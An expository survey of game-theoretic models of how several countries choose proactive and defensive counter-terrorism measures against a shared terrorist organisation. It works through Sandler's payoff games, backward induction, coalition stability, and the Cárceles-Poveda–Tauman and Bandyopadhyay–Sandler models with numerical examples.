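# Multi-stage games of countries defending against a common terrorist organisation

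## Two kinds of counter-terrorism and how a staged game is solved

Several countries sometimes face the same terrorist organisation; al-Qaeda is the usual example. Each government's security policy changes the danger to the others. Raiding a training camp makes every target safer, while fortifying a border may only divert attacks to a neighbouring country. Economists and political scientists study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In most of their models, governments first spend on offensive action, protection or both, and the organisation then divides its attacks among them. Researchers use these models to work out when governments will cooperate, how long the cooperation will last, and who will gain or lose from it.

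Proactive measures weaken the organisation itself by targeting its members, money, weapons, camps or sponsors. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) gives as one example the American raid on Libya in April 1986, which followed a West Berlin discotheque bombing that Libya had allegedly supported. Defensive measures protect a country's own territory and people by making attacks there harder to carry out or more likely to fail. The standard example is the metal detector, which American airports installed in January 1973. Many papers use "pre-emption" and "deterrence" for roughly the same two categories.

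After the detectors were installed, aircraft hijackings fell steeply and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Researchers call such a shift deflection, or transference, and the games below concern deflection from a well-protected country to a less protected one. Proactive measures can cause backlash, in which a strike wins the organisation new recruits or sympathisers, but the simplest models leave this out.

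Proactive measures against a common enemy are a public good, because no target can be excluded from the benefit and one country's safety does not reduce another's. The government that sends the soldiers pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, so it does too little. Its neighbours free ride, doing even less because the raids already protect them. Governments spend too much on defence that only deflects attacks, because each counts the attacks it avoids and ignores the ones that land elsewhere.

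The problem is milder within a single country because a central government can weigh the effects of its measures on all the targets it protects, as Sandler and Arce (2007) point out in *Terrorism*. No authority is responsible for doing this across countries.

### Two games with the same numbers

Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, modelled each problem as a small two-country game using the numbers 4 and 6. Payoffs are net benefits relative to neither country acting, and Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

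In the proactive game, a strike raises each country's payoff by 4 but lowers the payoff of the country that carries it out by 6. If only one country strikes, it gets 4 − 6 = −2 and the other gets 4. If both strike, each gets 8 − 6 = 2.

| | Country 2 strikes | Country 2 does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 strikes | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| Country 1 does nothing | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Country 2 strikes, Country 1 gets 2 by striking too and 4 by doing nothing. If Country 2 does nothing, Country 1 gets −2 by striking and 0 by doing nothing. Country 1 is therefore better off doing nothing in either case, and so is Country 2 by the same reasoning. Both get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had struck. The outcome (nothing, nothing) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its own choice alone. A game in which each player's best choice leads to a worse result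 for both than cooperation would is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the defensive game, a country that protects itself gains 6, but each country loses 4. The defender's loss consists of the expense of the guards and the greater risk to its citizens abroad. The other country's loss is the damage from attacks diverted to it.

| | Country 2 defends | Country 2 does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 defends | −2, −2 | 2, −4 |
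| Country 1 does nothing | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each country does better by defending, whether its neighbour also defends (−2 rather than −4) or does nothing (2 rather than 0). Both therefore defend and get −2 each, although they would each have got 0 if neither had acted. This is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the problem here is too much action, much as in an arms race. The losses grow with the number of countries, and if ten countries all defended, each would get 6 − 40 = −34.

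Arce and Sandler (2005), in *Counterterrorism*, examined what happens when a government can choose either measure. Sandler and Siqueira (2008) set out the combined game, with three choices for each country, in *Games and Terrorism*, a survey of the field. With Sandler's numbers, the nine possible results follow from a short table, because each is the sum of the effects of the two countries' choices.

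| Choice | Effect on own payoff | Effect on the other country | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defend | +2 | −4 | −2 |

Defending is best for a country acting in its own interest (first column), but striking is best for the two countries together (last column). The two columns rank the actions in exactly opposite order, which is why mutual defence, the only equilibrium, also has the lowest combined payoff of the nine outcomes. Letting governments do both at once does not solve the problem, because on these numbers a country nets 0 from striking and defending but 2 from defending alone.

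The result depends on the countries being alike. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) changes the proactive game so that an American strike brings the United States 8, because it is the favourite target, and still brings the European Union 4. The United States now nets 2 by striking alone, so it strikes whatever the European Union does, and the European Union free-rides. In the three-way choice, however, a benefit of 8 only makes striking equal to defence, which also yields 2. The private benefit has to exceed 8 before the main target switches from defence to striking. Arce and Sandler found that a government's reliance on defence can disappear when it attracts a disproportionate share of the attacks, so an organisation that concentrates its attacks on one country can help the countries solve their shared problem.

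Not every proactive game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sandler and Arce also considered a threat that only a combined operation can reduce. If both countries strike, each gains 2, as before, but a country that strikes alone loses 4 and achieves nothing. Then (strike, strike) and (nothing, nothing) are both equilibria. Neither country gains by abandoning a joint operation, but each needs to be confident that the other will take part.

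### From fixed payoffs to a cost function

In a two-by-two game a country either defends or it doesn't. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global terrorism*, let governments choose how much to do, and gave each country people and property abroad as well as at home. As the two economists later summarised it, Country 1 chooses its effort θ₁ to minimise

C₁ = E(θ₁) + π₁(θ₁, θ₂) · h(θ₁) + π₂(θ₁, θ₂) · a(θ₂).

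E is the expense of the policy, π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the attack comes in Country 1 or Country 2, h is the damage Country 1 expects from an attack at home, and a is the damage to Country 1's citizens and property from an attack in Country 2. The formula applies to both kinds of measure, but they change the probabilities differently. More defence by Country 1 lowers π₁ and raises π₂, while more proactive effort lowers both.

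The term a(θ₂) changes the conclusion about defence. Country 1's guards send some attacks abroad, which harms Country 2, but they also protect Country 2's citizens who live in or visit Country 1. A government acting alone ignores both effects. Sandler and Siqueira found that governments defend too much when attacks damage only interests at home, and too little when terrorism is globalised and a country's people are at risk everywhere. Sandler's example of the second case is Greece, where the group November 17 attacked American, NATO and other foreign targets for decades. Police made the first arrests only in 2002, after an accidental explosion. Greece had borne little of the damage, so it had little reason to spend heavily on preventing it. Sandler and Siqueira also found that governments usually take too few proactive measures.

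Most later work starts from these two papers, but the organisation makes no real decision in either. In Arce and Sandler's game, its response is built into the payoffs, as the loss of 4 that one country's defence imposes on the other. In Sandler and Siqueira's, it attacks whichever target offers the better opportunity, according to a probability function whose slopes they chose. It has no budget, costs or aims that could alter its response, so the models cannot be used to work out how many attacks it would move or whether it would attack less overall. Das and Roy Chowdhury (2008), in *Deterrence, Preemption and Panic*, also object that the assumed spillovers, the effects of one country's measures on another, may be wrong. Making the organisation a player addresses these problems, and usually means a game in stages.

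### Solving from the last stage back

Staged games are solved by backward induction, which means first working out what the last player will do in every situation it might face, then working out what the earlier player should do given those responses.

In an invented example, one government faces one organisation. The government first chooses whether to freeze the organisation's funds, at a cost of 3, or leave them alone. The organisation sees this choice and then launches either a large campaign, causing damage of 10, or a small one, causing damage of 4. The organisation's gain is the damage minus its own costs, and a freeze raises those costs.

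| | Organisation's gain, large campaign | Organisation's gain, small campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Funds left alone | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Funds frozen | 10 − 9 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

The solution starts with the last stage, the organisation's choice of campaign. With its funds intact, the organisation prefers the large campaign (5 against 3), and with its funds frozen, it prefers the small one (2 against 1). Given these choices, the government loses 10 if it does nothing and 3 + 4 = 7 if it freezes the funds, so it freezes them.

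Suppose the organisation announces that it will launch the large campaign whatever happens. A government that believed this would leave the funds alone, since a freeze would bring its loss to 13. The organisation would then launch the large campaign, which is its best choice when its funds are untouched. Neither side could gain by changing its plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is a bluff, because once the funds were frozen, carrying it out would bring the organisation 1 instead of 2. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs by requiring every player's choice to be best at every stage, including stages the players never reach. Backward induction finds these equilibria, and the multi-stage models rely on them.

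The result depends on the order of moves. Suppose the two sides choose at the same moment, so the organisation cannot see the freeze before it settles on a campaign. The government must then take the size of the campaign as given. Freezing the funds would raise its loss from 10 to 13 against a large campaign and from 4 to 7 against a small one, so it never freezes them. The organisation launches the large campaign, and the loss is 10. Das and Roy Chowdhury note that in their model, too, the best level of proactive measures would be zero if everyone moved at once. Such measures are worthwhile in these games because the organisation sees them, or feels their effects, and attacks less. Visible defence can be useful for a related reason. Sandler and Siqueira's survey reports 2007 work by Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson and by Zhuang and Bier in which a defender does at least as well by moving first,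 because guards that the attacker can see may steer it towards less valuable targets.

With two countries the last stage becomes a problem of division. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler give a general version. The organisation has resources L, which shrink as the countries' combined proactive effort grows, and it splits them into l₁ and l₂. Terrorism in Country 1 is γ₁f(l₁), where f rises more and more slowly and the factor γ₁ falls as Country 1 defends itself better; Country 2 has the matching expression. If v₁ and v₂ are the values the organisation places on terrorism in each country, it divides its resources so that

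v₁γ₁f′(l₁) = v₂γ₂f′(l₂).

In words, the last unit of resources must bring the same gain in either place, or the organisation would move it.

As an illustration, let f be the square root, let the two countries be equally attractive, and let L be 100. With no defence anywhere, γ is 1 in both countries, the organisation splits L equally, and each country suffers terrorism of about 7.1. If Country 1's defence halves γ₁, the organisation sends 20 units there and 80 to its neighbour. Terrorism falls to about 2.2 in Country 1 and rises to about 8.9 in Country 2. If instead proactive measures cut L from 100 to 64, terrorism falls to about 5.7 in both. Deflection now results from the organisation's own choice, and it is only partial, since the neighbour's loss is smaller than the defender's gain. If both countries defend, the split returns to 50 and 50 and each suffers about 3.5. Whether this is worthwhile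 depends on the cost of defence, which was already included in the fixed payoffs of the small game.

Once the last stage is solved, each government substitutes the organisation's response into its own cost function and chooses its best measures, given the other government's choice.

### How governments answer one another

Measures are strategic substitutes if a country does less when others do more, and strategic complements if it also does more. Neither pattern can occur in the two-by-two games, because a strike always changes the striker's payoff by −2 and defence always changes the defender's by +2, whatever the neighbour does. The pattern matters a great deal when governments choose how much to strike or defend.

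Proactive measures are usually substitutes. Once a neighbour's raids have weakened the organisation, one more raid achieves less. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe an extreme case in which each unit of effort costs the same in both countries, however much either supplies. Suppose Country 1 wants ten raids in total and Country 2, which suffers less, wants six. Each country carries out only the raids needed to bring the total up to the number it wants. The only pair of choices consistent with this is ten raids by Country 1 and none by Country 2.

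Defensive measures are usually complements. When one country puts up barriers, attacks shift to its neighbour, where an extra guard becomes more valuable, so the neighbour adds guards too. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler derive this for similar countries. If the countries are very unequal, one of them may reduce its defences instead.

The distinction also determines what happens when one country commits before the others. A leader in proactive measures knows that the more it does, the less the follower will do. It therefore does less, shifting some of the burden to the follower, and total proactive effort falls. A leader in defence knows that fortifying itself will lead other countries to do the same, so it fortifies less, which removes some of the excess. Sandler and Siqueira concluded in 2006 that leadership tends to make defence less inefficient and proactive measures more so, and that it can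 never bring targeted countries to the right policy on either.

### The right policy, and who would agree to it

"Right" means the joint optimum, which is the set of measures that minimises the countries' total cost, including every spillover among them but excluding the organisation's gains and losses. In the proactive game both countries strike at the joint optimum, and in the defensive game neither defends. When governments can choose how much of a measure to take, a government acting alone adds raids until the last one saves it only as much as that raid cost. At the joint optimum, the savings from the last raid to all the countries together equal its cost.

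A coalition, a group of countries that act together, might reach the joint optimum or come near it. But governments are free to stay out, so a coalition is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Checking either condition means working out what every country would do after the change. This again requires backward induction, with a membership stage placed before the others.

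In a three-country version of Sandler's proactive game, a strike still costs 6 and gives every country 4, and coalition members do whatever is best for the coalition as a whole. A country acting alone never strikes, but two countries in a coalition do, because each strike brings the pair 8. Both members strike and each nets 8 − 6 = 2, while the outsider gets 8 without striking. If a member left, the strikes would stop and its payoff would fall from 2 to 0, so it stays. If the outsider joined, all three would strike and each would net 12 − 6 = 6, which is less than the 8 the outsider already gets. The coalition of two is therefore stable. The full coalition is unstable because any member could raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by leaving, even though the three countries' combined payoff is 18 in the full coalition and only 12 with the coalition of two.

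That example assumes one kind of cooperation, but researchers use the word for at least four. A government may join a group for the benefits of membership. In the model of Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman (2011), as Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe it, countries that cooperate on proactive measures can also gain politically or economically. Joining for such benefits does not by itself mean that the members set their budgets together. Das and Roy Chowdhury use cooperation in the stronger sense of setting measures jointly, and compare the outcome with what governments do separately.

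Sharing intelligence can do harm if governments still choose their defences separately. Sandler argued that each government can then use the shared information about the organisation's preferred targets to deflect attacks more effectively, which worsens the defensive race.

The last kind is payment. A rich country may subsidise raids by a poorer one, as in the foreign-aid models that Bandyopadhyay and Sandler review, while the recipient still decides how much to do. In the two-country proactive game, Country 2 could offer Country 1 a payment of 3 if it strikes. Each country would then get 1 instead of 0, though each would get 2 if both struck.

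## Many countries and an attacker who divides its resources: Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman

*A Strategic Analysis of the War against Terror* (Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman, 2007) combines most of these elements in one game: any number of countries, two kinds of measure, and a terrorist organisation that decides where to spend a limited budget. It also derives which countries cooperate instead of assuming it. Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman set out the full game in slides from October 2007. The journal version, *A strategic analysis of the war against transnational terrorism* (2011), has the same two stages and again identifies the cooperating countries from their power and their benefit from cooperation. The 2007 paper was one of only four earlier works that Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009) named, in *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, as allowing for both kinds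 of measure in one model.

### The two stages

In the first stage, the members of a group of countries choose their proactive effort. Each member i picks its own xᵢ, at the same time as the others and without consulting them. Countries outside the group make no proactive effort. If the organisation starts with resources R₀, the members' combined effort Σx leaves it with

R = R₀ exp(−ε Σx),

where ε measures how effective the effort is. Each further unit of effort destroys the same fraction of whatever remains. With ε = 0.1, one unit leaves about 90 per cent of the original resources and two units leave about 82 per cent.

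Everyone then learns R, and the second stage begins. Every country, inside the group or outside it, spends yᵢ on defence, while the organisation divides R among the countries, sending Rᵢ against country i. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The expected damage in country i is

λᵢ = PᵢRᵢ / yᵢ.

Doubling the resources sent against a country doubles the damage, and doubling the country's defence halves the damage. The damage also increases with P, the country's political and economic power. The organisation wants to maximise the total damage across all countries.

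Each government wants to minimise its own loss,

Lᵢ = yᵢ + vᵢλᵢ + ½γᵢxᵢ² − bᵢxᵢ.

The first two terms are the country's spending on defence and the damage it expects, where v is the money value it puts on a unit of damage. The third is the cost of proactive effort, and a high γ means the country is inefficient at it. Both v and γ had other meanings in the earlier general formula for dividing resources. The last term is a private benefit that a member gets for each unit of effort it contributes, as long as it has at least one partner. Rossi de Oliveira and Silva (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Collective Counterterror Retaliation*, give international recognition and trade deals open only to members as examples.

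Bandyopadhyay and Sandler also place proactive measures before defensive ones in their model, reasoning that raids can shrink the threat and so reduce the need for guards, while guards seldom remove the need for raids against a determined enemy.

The second stage resembles the Colonel Blotto game. In Borel's 1921 version, two players each divide one unit among several positions, and whoever has more in a majority of them wins. Players usually randomise in the solutions to Blotto games. Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium in which nobody randomises, partly because a small increase in spending changes the damage slightly instead of turning a defeat into a victory.

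### Solving the second stage

Suppose a government expects the organisation to send Rᵢ against it. One more unit of defence costs 1 and prevents damage worth vᵢPᵢRᵢ/yᵢ². The government keeps adding defence until the two are equal, which happens at

yᵢ = √(vᵢPᵢRᵢ).

At that point, the monetary value of the damage the country still expects equals its defence spending, yᵢ. Its total loss in this stage is therefore 2yᵢ.

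The organisation gets Pᵢ/yᵢ of damage from each unit of resources it sends to country i. If one country offered more than the rest, the organisation would send everything there. The other governments, expecting no attacks, would drop their defences, and the organisation would then do better by attacking them instead. The choices are consistent only if Pᵢ/yᵢ is the same in every country, which makes defence proportional to power. Let q be the amount of defence per unit of power, so that yᵢ = qPᵢ everywhere. Combining this with the government's rule gives Rᵢ = q²Pᵢ/vᵢ, and since the amounts sent to all the countries must add up to R,

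q = √(R/C), where C is the sum of Pᵢ/vᵢ over all countries.

Expected damage in country i is then qPᵢ/vᵢ. Powerful countries draw more of the organisation's resources, and countries that put a high value on damage draw fewer.

Damage is proportional to the square root of the organisation's resources, which limits what proactive measures can achieve. Halving those resources reduces damage by only 29 per cent, because governments spend less on defence against a weaker enemy. This saves them money, so their total losses in this stage also fall by 29 per cent.

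Because governments and the attacker move at the same time, each government takes the attack it expects as given and does not spend on defence to divert it to another country. A single authority setting every country's defence at that moment would follow the same rule and spend the same amounts, so the wasteful race in Sandler's defensive game does not occur. Attacks still move from one country to another, as the example below shows.

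### Choosing proactive effort

In the first stage, each member knows that it will later lose 2yᵢ, and that this loss shrinks as the group's combined effort grows. One more unit of effort, whoever makes it, reduces q by the fraction ε/2, which saves country i an amount εyᵢ. The last unit of its own effort costs γᵢxᵢ. It stops where that cost equals the private benefit plus the saving, so

xᵢ = (bᵢ + εyᵢ)/γᵢ.

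If another member does more, y falls and country i wants to do less, so proactive efforts are strategic substitutes.

The right-hand side of the equation contains y, which depends on everyone's effort. Summing the equation over the members gives one condition on total effort. The amount the members want to supply falls as total effort rises, so only one total satisfies this condition. A few rounds of trial and error are enough to find it.

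Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's two-country example has powers of 1 and 2, with v = 1, γ = 1 and b = 0.1 for both countries, ε = 0.1 and R₀ = 1. Total effort is 0.370, which leaves the organisation with 0.964. C is 1 + 2 = 3, so q is √(0.964/3), or 0.567. Country 1 spends 0.567 on defence and Country 2 spends 1.134. Country 1's effort is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.567 = 0.157, and Country 2's is 0.213. Most of Country 1's effort comes from the benefit of membership, and about a third comes from the wish to weaken the organisation.

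Each row after the first in the next table changes one number in this example.

| | Effort, Country 1 | Effort, Country 2 | Resources left | Damage, Country 1 | Damage, Country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.964 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| R₀ rises from 1 to 5 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 4.720 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| Country 2's power rises from 2 to 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.957 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
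| Country 2's γ rises from 1 to 5 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.980 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Country 2's b rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.926 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Country 2's v rises from 1 to 5 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.956 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Facing an organisation five times as rich, the two countries increase their total effort by more than half, but damage still more than doubles in both. When Country 2 becomes more powerful, it draws attacks away from Country 1, which then spends less on raids and on guards. Country 1 is better off with a powerful neighbour, for much the same reason that the European Union could free ride on the United States in Sandler and Arce's game. A larger private benefit for Country 2 helps both countries, since Country 2 strikes more and Country 1 cuts its own effort only slightly. (The slides print the values of b in that comparison as 1 and 5, but the efforts listed beside them fit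 only 0.1 and 0.5.)

The members put in too little effort, as usual. If the two countries chose their efforts jointly but still defended themselves separately, each would choose about 0.27.

### Where the attacks go

The last row of the table shows deflection in the model. Country 2 now values a unit of damage at 5 instead of 1, perhaps because its voters have become less tolerant of casualties, while Country 1's parameters are unchanged. Damage falls from 1.13 to 0.33 in Country 2 but rises from 0.57 to 0.83 in Country 1, even though both countries strike harder and leave the organisation slightly weaker.

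If the organisation divided its resources as before, Country 2 would now want to spend more than twice as much on defence. That would make it a poor target, so the organisation moves resources to Country 1, and Country 1 increases its defence. The movement stops when a unit of resources again does equal damage in both countries. By then the organisation has cut what it sends to Country 2 from 0.64 to 0.27 and raised what it sends to Country 1 from 0.32 to 0.68. Both countries have increased their defence by 46 per cent, so Country 2 still spends exactly twice as much as Country 1, and comparing their budgets would not explain why the attacks had moved.

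Country 1's defence spending plus its expected damage rises from 1.13 to 1.65. The extra proactive effort does almost nothing to prevent this: the damage in Country 1 is 0.826, and would have been 0.830 if both countries had kept their efforts at the old level. However highly Country 2 comes to value damage, the damage in Country 1 cannot exceed about 0.98, because by then the organisation is sending practically all its resources there.

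The direction of the shift depends on what the organisation wants. In this model it counts damage in the same units everywhere, regardless of how much the victims mind. If it instead wanted to cause the greatest loss as the governments value it, a unit of resources sent to country i would be worth vᵢPᵢ/yᵢ to the organisation, and equalising this across countries would make it send more to the country with the higher v. With the numbers in the last row, damage would be about 0.29 in Country 1 and 0.59 in Country 2, both roughly half of their starting values, so Country 1 would gain from its neighbour's greater sensitivity. An organisation that attacks to put pressure on governments may well be closer to this second objective.

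The organisation always spends its whole fixed budget R, so any resources it withholds from one country must go to another. In Das and Roy Chowdhury's model, by contrast, it chooses how much to attack in total after seeing the countries' defences, and better protection in one country can leave attacks on the others unchanged or even reduce them.

### Gaining from inefficiency

Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman found that a country can gain when its raids become more expensive. A higher γ makes the country do less, and the other members, knowing this, do more to make up part of the difference.

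In an example with ten identical countries, all members of the group, P, v, γ and ε equal 1, b equals 0, and the organisation has resources of 100. Each country makes an effort of 0.41, and together they reduce the organisation's resources to 1.7. Each member loses 0.902 in total, made up of 0.084 for raids, 0.409 for defence and 0.409 for damage. If γ doubles in one country, its effort falls to 0.21 and each of the other nine raises its effort to 0.42. The organisation is left with slightly more resources, so the inefficient country's combined loss from defence and damage rises from 0.818 to 0.847. But its spending on raids falls from 0.084 to 0.045, and its total loss falls to 0.891. As a result of the change, the loss of each of the other nine countries rises from 0.902 to 0.936.

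The cost of raids falls because it depends on the square of effort. Let s be the country's share of the group's total of P/γ, which is one tenth for each country before the change. When efforts are very large, a 1 per cent rise in γ makes the country cut its effort by about (1 − s) per cent. This cut lowers its cost by twice that percentage, while the higher γ raises the cost by 1 per cent. With s at one tenth, effort falls by 0.9 per cent and cost by 0.8 per cent. If s is more than half, the cost rises because the other countries take over too little of the work.

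A lower bill isn't enough, since the country must also put up with a stronger organisation. When b is 0, the country comes out ahead only if

εx > 2/(1 − 2s),

where x is the group's total effort. As the organisation keeps the fraction exp(−εx) of its resources, this condition translates into how much of the organisation the group is destroying. A country with a share of one tenth gains only if the group destroys more than 92 per cent of it. For a share of one third, which is Country 1's position in the two-country example, the figure is 99.8 per cent. With the small private benefits in that example, R₀ would have to exceed about 58 million before Country 1 gained from inefficiency. With ten equal countries and ε = 1, it only has to exceed 7.6. The effect therefore belongs to large groups whose members each do a small part of a very successful campaign.

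Economists have found the same incentive in models of pollution, where a country may prefer an expensive way of cutting emissions because other countries then expect it to cut less, and so cut more themselves.

### Who joins

So far the group's membership has been fixed. To find out which countries would join, Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman look for a group that is stable in the sense given earlier. They also allow b to be negative, as it might be for a government whose voters or trading partners object to the campaign.

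Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's main result is that if b is zero or positive for every country, the only stable group contains all of them. In the previous section's three-country example, the full coalition was unstable because a new member had to strike for the coalition's sake, at a loss to itself. In Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's group, joining allows a country to strike, but it still chooses its own effort and never has to do more than suits it. Because the cost depends on the square of effort, the first small amount has almost no cost, and it brings the private benefit and slightly weakens the enemy.

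Governments with a negative b have something to weigh up. Inside the group, country i wants to make some effort only if bᵢ + εyᵢ is above zero. Since yᵢ is qPᵢ, this is the same as

bᵢ/Pᵢ > −εq.

The right-hand side is the same for every country, so countries can be ranked by b/P, with a single cutoff separating members from outsiders. The cost of effort, γ, does not affect the ranking because it changes how much effort a member makes but not whether it makes any. The value a country puts on damage matters only through q, which is the same for all countries.

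The resulting algorithm ranks the countries from highest b/P to lowest. It starts with the first country alone and checks whether the second would choose a positive effort if it joined. If so, it adds the second and checks the third, continuing until a country would choose no effort. The check must be repeated because each new member lowers q, which raises the cutoff for the next country.

Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman apply the algorithm to five countries that differ only in b, with P = v = γ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The next table gives each country's effort for four values of R₀. The figures come from solving the equations and match those on the slides to within 0.01, with one exception.

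| | R₀ = 1 | R₀ = 10 | R₀ = 100 | R₀ = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 (b = 0.1) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Country 2 (b = −0.1) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| Country 3 (b = −0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Country 4 (b = −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Country 5 (b = −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Cutoff for b/P | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.42 | −1.11 |

The exception is Country 1's effort when R₀ is 1. The slides give this as 0.14, which includes a private benefit that a country acting alone does not receive under the rules of the game.

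As the organisation's strength grows from 1 to 900, the group grows from one member to five. Every country defends more and suffers more damage when the organisation is stronger, so even a reluctant government has more to gain from weakening it. In a version of the game with many periods, governments repeat this calculation as the organisation gains or loses strength.

More effective raids have the same result. In another of Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's examples, R₀ is 5 and the values of b run from 0.1 down to −0.15. The group has two members when ε is 0.05 and all five when ε is 0.2.

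A powerful country can join even if it is quite reluctant. Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman reuse the values of b in the table but give Countries 3, 4 and 5 powers of 100, 200 and 300, leaving the first two at 1. Country 5 now joins and makes an effort of 0.17, although each unit carries a political burden of 1, while Country 2 stays out even though its burden would be only 0.1 per unit. Country 5 is much less reluctant per unit of power, and it stands to lose 300 times as much as Country 2 from the organisation's attacks.

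### When the other members react

The algorithm checks whether a country would want to make some effort once inside the group, but stability requires that the country be better off inside than outside after the others adjust to its choice. When a country joins and starts striking, the other members strike less, a loss it avoids by staying out. The proof on the 2007 slides infers the second condition from the first without allowing for this loss.

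In the five-country table, the difference matters only when R₀ is 900. Country 5's total loss as a member is then 22.26. If it left and the other four kept their efforts unchanged, its loss would be 22.27, so it would stay. But the other four would do a little more after it left, which would lower its loss to 22.25. Country 5 is therefore better off leaving, and the stable group has four members. The groups of two and three in the table pass the stricter test.

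The result that every country joins when b isn't negative can fail for the same reason. When ten identical countries all join against an organisation with resources of 100, each loses 0.90. If one left, the other nine would each raise their effort from 0.41 to 0.44. The country that left would save the whole cost of its raids and lose only 0.88, so the full group is unstable.

Solving the equations for every group size from one to ten shows that only a group of three is stable. The three members lose 2.10 each and the seven outsiders lose 1.73 each. A member that left would lose 2.15, and an outsider that joined would lose very slightly more than it does now. All ten countries would be far better off in the full group, but that group is not stable, even though no member has to do more than it wants.

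Whether a country gains by joining again depends on how much of the organisation the group destroys. When b is 0, a country gains by joining whenever the enlarged group would destroy less than about 86 per cent of the organisation's resources. In Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's two-country example, the members destroy less than 4 per cent, so neither has reason to leave. In the group of ten, they destroy 98 per cent, and the others' effort becomes valuable enough to make free riding worthwhile.

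A modest reward for taking part solves the problem in this case. If b were 0.1 for all ten countries, each would lose 0.74 if it stayed in the full group and 0.75 if it left, so all ten would stay. Rossi de Oliveira and Silva apply the same join-or-leave test to a coalition that sets its members' proactive measures jointly and requires a new member to do more than it would choose for itself.

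## Which of two countries goes on the offensive: Bandyopadhyay and Sandler

In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's two-stage game, governments defend themselves in order to send attacks elsewhere, which no government does in Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's game. The government that is worse at this usually goes on the offensive. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler published the 2009 working paper in the journal *Economica* in 2011.

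### A contest over which country is hit

The two countries are H (home) and F (foreign). In the first stage, both governments choose their proactive effort at the same time. Their combined effort, m, determines T, the total damage the organisation will do in the two countries. Each additional unit of m reduces T, but by less than the previous unit, regardless of which country supplies it.

In the second stage, both governments know T and choose their defences, a_H and a_F. Defence does nothing to reduce T. It only affects where the attack comes, and the probability that it comes in H is

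p = α + (1 − α) · a_F / (a_H + a_F).

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the organisation's bias towards attacking H. On one reading of the formula, the organisation attacks H with probability α whatever the defences are, and otherwise is less likely to attack the better defended country. As in Sandler and Siqueira's model, the formula replaces a decision by the organisation, which Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe as passive in their 2023 review.

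A unit of defence costs c_H in H and c_F in F. Long borders, many entry points and a large number of possible targets all make this cost higher. For the moment, suppose that each country cares only about attacks on its own territory. H then minimises pT + c_H a_H, and F minimises (1 − p)T + c_F a_F. Each adds defence until the last unit costs as much as the damage it diverts:

(1 − α)T · a_F/(a_H + a_F)² = c_H and (1 − α)T · a_H/(a_H + a_F)² = c_F.

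Dividing one equation by the other gives a_F/a_H = c_H/c_F, so the two countries spend the same amount of money on defence, and the one with the lower unit cost gets more for it. Substituting this back gives

a_H = T(1 − α)c_F/(c_H + c_F)²,
a_F = T(1 − α)c_H/(c_H + c_F)²,
p = α + (1 − α)c_H/(c_H + c_F).

T does not appear in the last line. Proactive measures reduce the damage and the spending on guards, but they don't change the odds of which country the organisation attacks.

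As an example, let T be 100 and α be 0, and let defence cost three times as much in H as in F.

| | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a unit of defence | 3 | 1 |
| Units of defence | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| Spending on defence | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Probability of attack | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Expected damage | 75 | 25 |
| Total loss in this stage | 93.75 | 43.75 |

The two countries together spend 37.5 on defences that only divert attacks from one to the other, and T is still 100. If both halved their defences, the odds would stay at three to one and they would save 18.75. At the joint optimum, neither country spends anything on defence.

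If H adds guards, F adds some too, but if F adds guards, H cuts back, because an extra unit achieves little when its neighbour is so well defended. Defence is therefore a strategic complement for the low-cost defender and a strategic substitute for the high-cost one. With equal costs, neither country would respond to a small change by the other, and neither would gain by moving first. In the example, F would gain by moving first. It would raise its defence to 33.3, and H would then find no defence worthwhile. Total spending on defence would fall from 37.5 to 33.3. This fits Sandler and Siqueira's conclusion that leadership tends to make defence less inefficient, although here the leader fortifies more instead of less.

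### Who carries out the raids

Every loss in the table is proportional to the threat T, so weakening the organisation enough to cut T by one unit saves each country a fixed amount. H saves 0.94, of which 0.75 is expected damage and 0.19 is spending on guards. F saves only 0.44. H gains more because it is bad at diverting attacks and so suffers most of them.

Let each unit of proactive effort cost k_H in H and k_F in F, regardless of how much either country supplies. Suppose both costs are 10 and T = 100 exp(−m), so that extra effort reduces the threat at a rate of T per unit. H wants the raids to continue until 0.94T = 10, when T is 10.7 and m is 2.24. F would stop when T is 22.9 and m is 1.48. Because H's raids already exceed what F wants, H supplies all the effort and F free-rides.

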